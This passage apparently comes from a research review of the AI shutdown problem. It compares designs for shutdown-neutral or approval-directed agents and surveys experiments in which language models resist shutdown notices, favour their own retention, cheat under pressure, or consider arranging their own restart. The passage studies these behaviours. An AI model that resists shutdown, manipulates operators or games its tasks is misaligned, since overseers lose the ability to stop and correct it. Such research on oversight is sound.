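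Thornley concedes that neutral agents may arrange in advance to stop after bad news or to resist after good news. He expects most such arrangements to take more resources than the agents will spend, and the rest to be easy for people to notice. In one example, an agent would build a robot to keep it running after good news if the robot were free, but not if it cost $1. The pump machine's alarm takes 15 minutes and is still worthwhile for the machine, so the operators would have to make it much more burdensome or catch the machine arranging it.

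Thornley points out that an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make a successor that resisted shutdown, the agent would probably have to train a different one, and would then face its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wanted. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every form of resistance. These points are a good reason to worry less about copies, but a weaker one when the agent can call on other systems that already exist. A neutral agent has no objection to a helper that resists shutdown if the helper does the job better.

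POST-agents still protect themselves from accidents. Thornley measures an agent's lifespan by when it receives a shutdown signal, so being hit by a car before any signal arrives makes a robot's life worse but not shorter. A neutral robot will therefore wait for a gap in the traffic. For the same reason, it might resist someone trying to cut its power without sending the signal, just as Hudson's agents disable the unofficial tile.

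### Choosing what an overseer would approve

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the rating is of the choice, the agent can fully meet its goal even if the pump stays broken or the operators stop it a minute later. MONA, a more recent training method that Hudson contrasts with the Corrigibility Transformation, resembles this design in that it rewards each action according to a human's prediction of the action's value. Hudson uses the system's own prediction instead.

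The pump machine fetches tools from another workshop only if the overseer would approve, so an overseer who dislikes theft can rule out taking them without having listed theft beforehand. The same applies to disabling the machine's off switch and to building helpers. If the overseer would want a helper to have an off switch, building a helper without one gets a low rating. These safeguards depend on how the overseer rates actions as well as on the form of the goal. If the overseer rated every action only by the chance of a working pump, disabling the machine's switch would get the highest rating, and the machine would do it.

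The main objection is that an overseer may be unable to judge the actions of a more capable agent. A plan could look excellent but contain a flaw that only the agent could find. Christiano answers that the overseer can have help, including from other approval-directed agents, so the quality of the ratings grows with the agent's abilities. This helps only if the helpers are honest and competent. Another problem is that the agent is supposed to follow the rating the overseer would give after long reflection, but training has to use the ratings people actually give, and these can reward an action for looking good.

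### Wanting to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking AI has an outcome goal, but the outcome is its own shutdown, which other agents avoid. An interruption therefore counts as success. Goldstein and Robinson also see such an AI as a useful tripwire. If it secretly learned to break into computer systems, it would have a reason to use that skill to switch itself off, which would warn its developers.

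An agent that can shut down at once has little use for resources. The incentive to acquire them returns if something prevents it from shutting down. Suppose the operators promise to switch the pump machine off once the pump works. The machine then has as much reason to seek better tools as any machine with the outcome goal, and it also has a reason to look for a quicker way to get the operators to switch it off. If it expects a 0.80 chance of shutdown from repairing the pump and a 0.95 chance from alarming the operators, it alarms them.

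One precaution against such manipulation is to give the machine an easy way to switch itself off in an emergency, so that it never needs to threaten anyone. But the easier this is, the less work the machine will do before switching itself off. The goal also doesn't cover successors, so a machine that built a helper to get itself switched off sooner would have no reason to ensure that anybody could later stop the helper.

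### Preparing to be stopped

An agent that loses nothing when people stop it may not try to make stopping safe. With the Corrigibility Transformation, for instance, the pump machine would still choose the higher-scoring repair (0.80) over the safer one (0.78), even though the workshop would flood if the operators interrupted the higher-scoring repair.

Hudson writes that designers can use the original goal to address harm from shutdown and to keep humans informed. As before, a penalty for floods would not help, so the designer would have to penalize the risky method itself, for instance by subtracting more than 0.02 for leaving a pipe open. A reward could similarly get the machine to report the loose wire on its off switch. Reporting takes working time worth about 0.017, so a reward of 0.02 would make up for it, but with a much larger reward the machine would gain by loosening wires itself.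 Each fix works only for a danger the designer has thought of.

A POST-agent handles the flood better because it gives some weight to a run that ends early. Suppose a flood subtracts 0.5 on the same scale as a working pump, and the weights are still 0.25 and 0.75.

Riskier repair: 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.475

Safer repair: 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.78 = 0.585

The machine chooses the safer repair without any special rule about pipes. Thornley counts this kind of foresight as an advantage over Armstrong's indifferent agents. But the machine wouldn't report the loose wire, because a neutral agent won't spend time just to make an early stop more likely.

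A shutdown-seeking machine might even prefer the riskier repair if a flood would make the operators switch it off permanently. An approval-directed machine would choose the safer repair and report the wire, provided the overseer would think to ask what happens if someone stops the machine halfway through.

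## What training and tests on language models show

Developers adjust a language model in training until its outputs earn high rewards, rather than writing down its goal as an engineer could for the pump machine. Users then describe tasks to the model in ordinary words. A model might come to aim at trying because its training rewarded attempts, or it might only act that way because a user's prompt asked it to try.

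### Goals that fit the training

The 2021 power-seeking theorems count rearrangements of an agent's rewards whether or not training could produce them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only goals that fit an agent's training. A goal fits if everything the agent does in training is the best way to pursue that goal. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit that training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

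In their theorem, a trained agent faces a new situation where one action shuts it down and no path leads back to anything it saw in training. Any rearrangement of the rewards in this new region still fits the training. Shutdown gives its reward only once, because the run then ends, but the agent can visit some other states repeatedly. If there are n such states, the swapping argument from the Pac-Man example shows that, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

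The agent also has to be patient. If it reaches a resting state at step k and stays there, the visits are worth this many immediate ones:

γᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)

A state counts towards n only if this number is above 1. With a discount rate of 0.9, resting states up to 22 steps away count.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit its training. The random choice is the hardest to accept, because the CoinRun agent learned to go where the coin had always been, which is nothing like a random reshuffling of rewards.

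They do not discuss attempt goals, but their definition helps show why training might fail to produce one. Suppose engineers train the pump machine only on afternoons when nobody interrupts, and it learns to follow the most promising plan. The outcome goal, the goal of trying as hard as possible, and as-if-uninterrupted scoring all fit this training, so it gives no reason to expect one of them over the others.

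To tell them apart, the engineers would have to train the machine with interruptions and a switch it could disable, and reward it with the score it would have earned if it had not been interrupted. If it learned to leave the switch alone, it could not have the plain outcome goal, which favours disabling the switch. But it could still have the outcome goal combined with the kind of narrow aversion Thornley warned about, and then disable a different switch.

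*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, which Krakovna later wrote with two other researchers, considers smaller changes of setting. It starts with a setting where every nearly optimal agent shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, agents that meet a stricter standard of near-optimality take fewer than N + 1 steps. The proof excludes "playing dead", where an agent moves to a state that closely resembles shutdown but can leave it. For language models, the paper gives a limit on how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as the input changes. Good behaviour in a test is therefore better evidence about similar situations than about the wholly new ones in the 2023 theorem.

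### When steps towards a result earn reward

An engineer who wants a machine to learn to try has to reward something other than the finished repair, and steps towards the repair are an obvious choice. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied what can go wrong when a reward function rewards such steps.

Their smallest example has three states. An agent starts in an ordinary state worth 0 points, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches an intermediate state worth −1 point, where it can stay or move on to a goal worth M points. The goal leads back to the ordinary state. Suppose M is 20, ε is 1/50, and a faulty reward function gives 1 point for the intermediate state instead of subtracting 1.

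| Policy | True average reward per step | Average under the faulty rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving on to the goal | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

An agent trained on the faulty rewards stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst policy by the true rewards. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight tendency to reward states for what they lead to can cause this, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

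A system can learn such rewards from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour may favour the one that seems likely to lead to better results later, but a common training method treats the choice as a judgement only of what happens in the clips. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Agents with rewards learned this way stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

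Marklund and colleagues apply the idea to an agent whose users want it to shut down. If the agent earns some reward for steps towards shutdown, it may avoid completing the shutdown so that it can keep taking those steps. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, avoids shutdown so that it can win more games.

An attempt goal deliberately treats a means as an end, so it can go wrong in the same way. When the pump machine earned credit by the hour, it gained by loosening bolts and tightening them again. Marklund and colleagues describe a simulated boat race in which an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the lap. This problem arises when an agent earns credit for every repetition, so a machine that earns credit only for starting its one attempt has no reason to start again.

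They also mention a 1999 method, by Andrew Ng and colleagues, for rewarding progress without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state a progress score Φ and adds a reward for each move from state s to state s′:

Added reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Loosening a bolt then subtracts the reward that tightening it added, so the machine can't gain by stalling and repeating the two. But the method leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a machine that gained by disabling its off switch before still does.

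Another scheme comes closer to requiring the best available choice. It scores each action by how far that action falls short of the best one, so a perfect agent earns 0 however long it runs. If the scores are exact, the best policies remain the best, including any that begin with the switch. Agents trained on learned approximations of these scores did poorly.

### Unfinished tasks and a shutdown notice

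Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known test of whether language models resist shutdown, published in a journal in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. *The Law of Stop* reports that the study included over 100,000 trials and that the highest resistance rate for any model was 97%.

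Instructions greatly changed these rates. When the user's message told models to allow shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% with a clearer version of the instruction and to 2% with a version that put shutdown above any other instruction. *The Law of Stop* adds that models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

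Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did. The models had been told both to solve the problems and to allow shutdown, and had to work out which instruction came first. Thorstad reports that when the team strengthened the shutdown instruction and told three models exactly how to comply, they stopped resisting. They still didn't resist when the team also told them that a more capable system would replace them.

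BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small independent check on OpenAI's o4-mini. With an instruction in the system prompt to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's study. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in 100 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Given these results, the models in this test probably had no strong, general drive to survive. But the results fit the standard argument for self-preservation quite well if a model treats solving the maths problems as an outcome goal. Telling the model that shutdown comes first changes its goal, much as a large enough value on leaving the switch alone changed the pump machine's choice. The ambiguity reply explains why the models gave the task so much weight, but they could still have resisted shutdown for the sake of the task.

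Thorstad also urges caution because the study used a single task and the models could do no real harm. He thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4, which seems a little too generous to the other models, since o4-mini resisted shutdown 23.4% of the time despite an instruction to allow it.

A model can also fail to stop because it never notices the request. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had models run a routine check on a server and asked them to halt partway through. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs, and issued about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the request when it appeared inside a command's output. They always acknowledged it when it appeared as a message in the conversation, but finished the check anyway. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same set-up. A separate program that ended the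 run from outside worked in all 120 of its trials, whatever the model.

*ShutdownMod*, the most recent of these tests, covers newer models and more realistic work. It inserted a request to stop into recorded work on software tasks and tested how each of seven models responded. The 63,000 trials used two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator.

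Most of the agents stopped, with overall non-compliance rates of 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting, while the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. In earlier runs without the signature check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%. Some of this earlier non-compliance may have been sensible caution, since a stop request with no proof of origin could be an attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones planted in its data.

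A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave.

| Stated reason for not stopping | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

The second and third reasons fit a goal that gives little credit for interrupted work. In one case, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it. In all three settings, models resisted least when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. If the task no longer matters, finishing it is not a reason to continue. But the requests also differed in other ways, and a model's stated reason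 may not be what caused its response.

### Protecting the task or protecting the model

Other tests give models a stake in their own survival beyond finishing one job. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether an organisation should replace an AI system with a better one. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the candidate to replace it. If it recommended keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second, its advice depended on its role. Most instruction-tuned models did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. The effect was strongest when the candidate was less than 2% better, which made either recommendation easy to defend.

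This is evidence of a bias that no assigned task explains, although the models only gave advice and did not act to stay in use. They may also have been playing the roles the prompt gave them. Wording about survival also seems to matter in Palisade's test. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade told them they would never run again. That seems to conflict with DeepMind's result, but DeepMind's models also had clear instructions.

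A case from ordinary use is harder to classify. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report of a disclosure by OpenAI, describes an internal model working as a research assistant. The model read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging its own restart, dropped the idea, saved notes for a handover and warned the researcher about the interruption. It also asked for a missing access key and, after receiving the key, moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not count this as misalignment, but said such preparation could make other incidents worse.

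A conscientious assistant with no interest in surviving might do the same to keep the research going, and so might a system that wanted to stay in operation. We can't tell which description is right from one observation in which both the work and the model's survival were at stake.

### Stronger and weaker wording

Several experiments have varied how urgent a user makes a goal sound. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two endings to 76 written scenarios. One stressed finishing the objective without interruption and keeping the resources to do so, while the other required openness and acceptance of human overrides. Qwen3-30B Instruct proposed or endorsed conduct such as avoiding shutdown in 81.69% of its valid answers with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. For the base version, which had no instruction training, the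 rate fell less, from 60.00% to 25.35%.

The contrast is striking, but the endings contain direct instructions about which means the model should favour, so the experiment mostly measures how well models follow such instructions. It doesn't show what a model would infer from a strongly worded goal alone.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer to that question. Five models played word and number puzzles they could win by cheating. The prompt told them to win, promised reward for winning and punishment for losing, or said their existence depended on winning. Separate instructions discouraged or forbade cheating. Both kinds of wording affected cheating less than the researchers had expected.

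Pressure made more difference in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which gave models coding tasks they could not complete honestly. Pressure multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.76, which would raise a 50% cheating rate to about 64%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 3.07. The models' answers to hypothetical dilemmas were only weakly related to what they did, so asking a model whether it would cut corners is a poor way to predict whether it will.

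Wording that asks for more effort can also improve a model's work without encouraging it to cheat, at least on tasks where nobody interrupts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In 76.8% of comparisons, judges preferred the version written after the model was urged to perform well. The rate was lowest for translation, at 61.8%.

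### Testing "achieve A" against "try to do A"

None of these experiments compares an instruction to achieve a result with an instruction to try to achieve it, and a search for one found none. A useful comparison would vary two things separately, the word "try" and the credit for an interrupted attempt. It could use four versions of the same request:

- Repair the fault.
- Try to repair the fault.
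- Repair the fault. If someone stops you, we will count the work as a success.
- Try to repair the fault. If someone stops you, we will count the attempt in full.

Researchers would assign these at random across the same tasks, send the same shutdown notice at the same points, and give no other instruction about whether the task or the shutdown takes priority. They would also need a version in which the model can influence whether a notice arrives, to test whether it tries to prevent shutdown as well as whether it refuses.

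The word "try" may well make no difference, because people often say "try to fix this" as a polite way of asking for a repair, and a model that has learned from their writing may read it that way. If only the sentence about credit reduced resistance, how interruptions are scored would matter more than the verb, as it did for the pump machine. The researchers should also measure the quality of the work on uninterrupted runs. Otherwise, a prompt that made models give up early would look like a success.

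Detecting small effects would take many runs. Detecting a fall in resistance from 10% to 5% takes about 430 independent runs for each wording, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. If the rate starts as low as *ShutdownMod*'s 0.8% on SWE-bench, detecting a fall to 0.4% takes about 5,800 runs for each wording. Repeated runs on the same task are not fully independent, so more runs would be needed in practice.

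Even a clear result would only show how models respond to prompts, as Hudson's results on language models do. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges the same limit, because it gives models their goals in context and can't show how they would act on goals acquired in training. To study goals acquired in training, researchers could train one group of models on rewards for finished results and another on as-if-uninterrupted scores, then give both groups identical prompts in unfamiliar tasks. If the groups still responded differently to shutdown, training would have caused the difference. But the second group might only have learned to accept the kind of notice it saw in training, as with the pump machine's switch, so the test would have to include other kinds of interruption.
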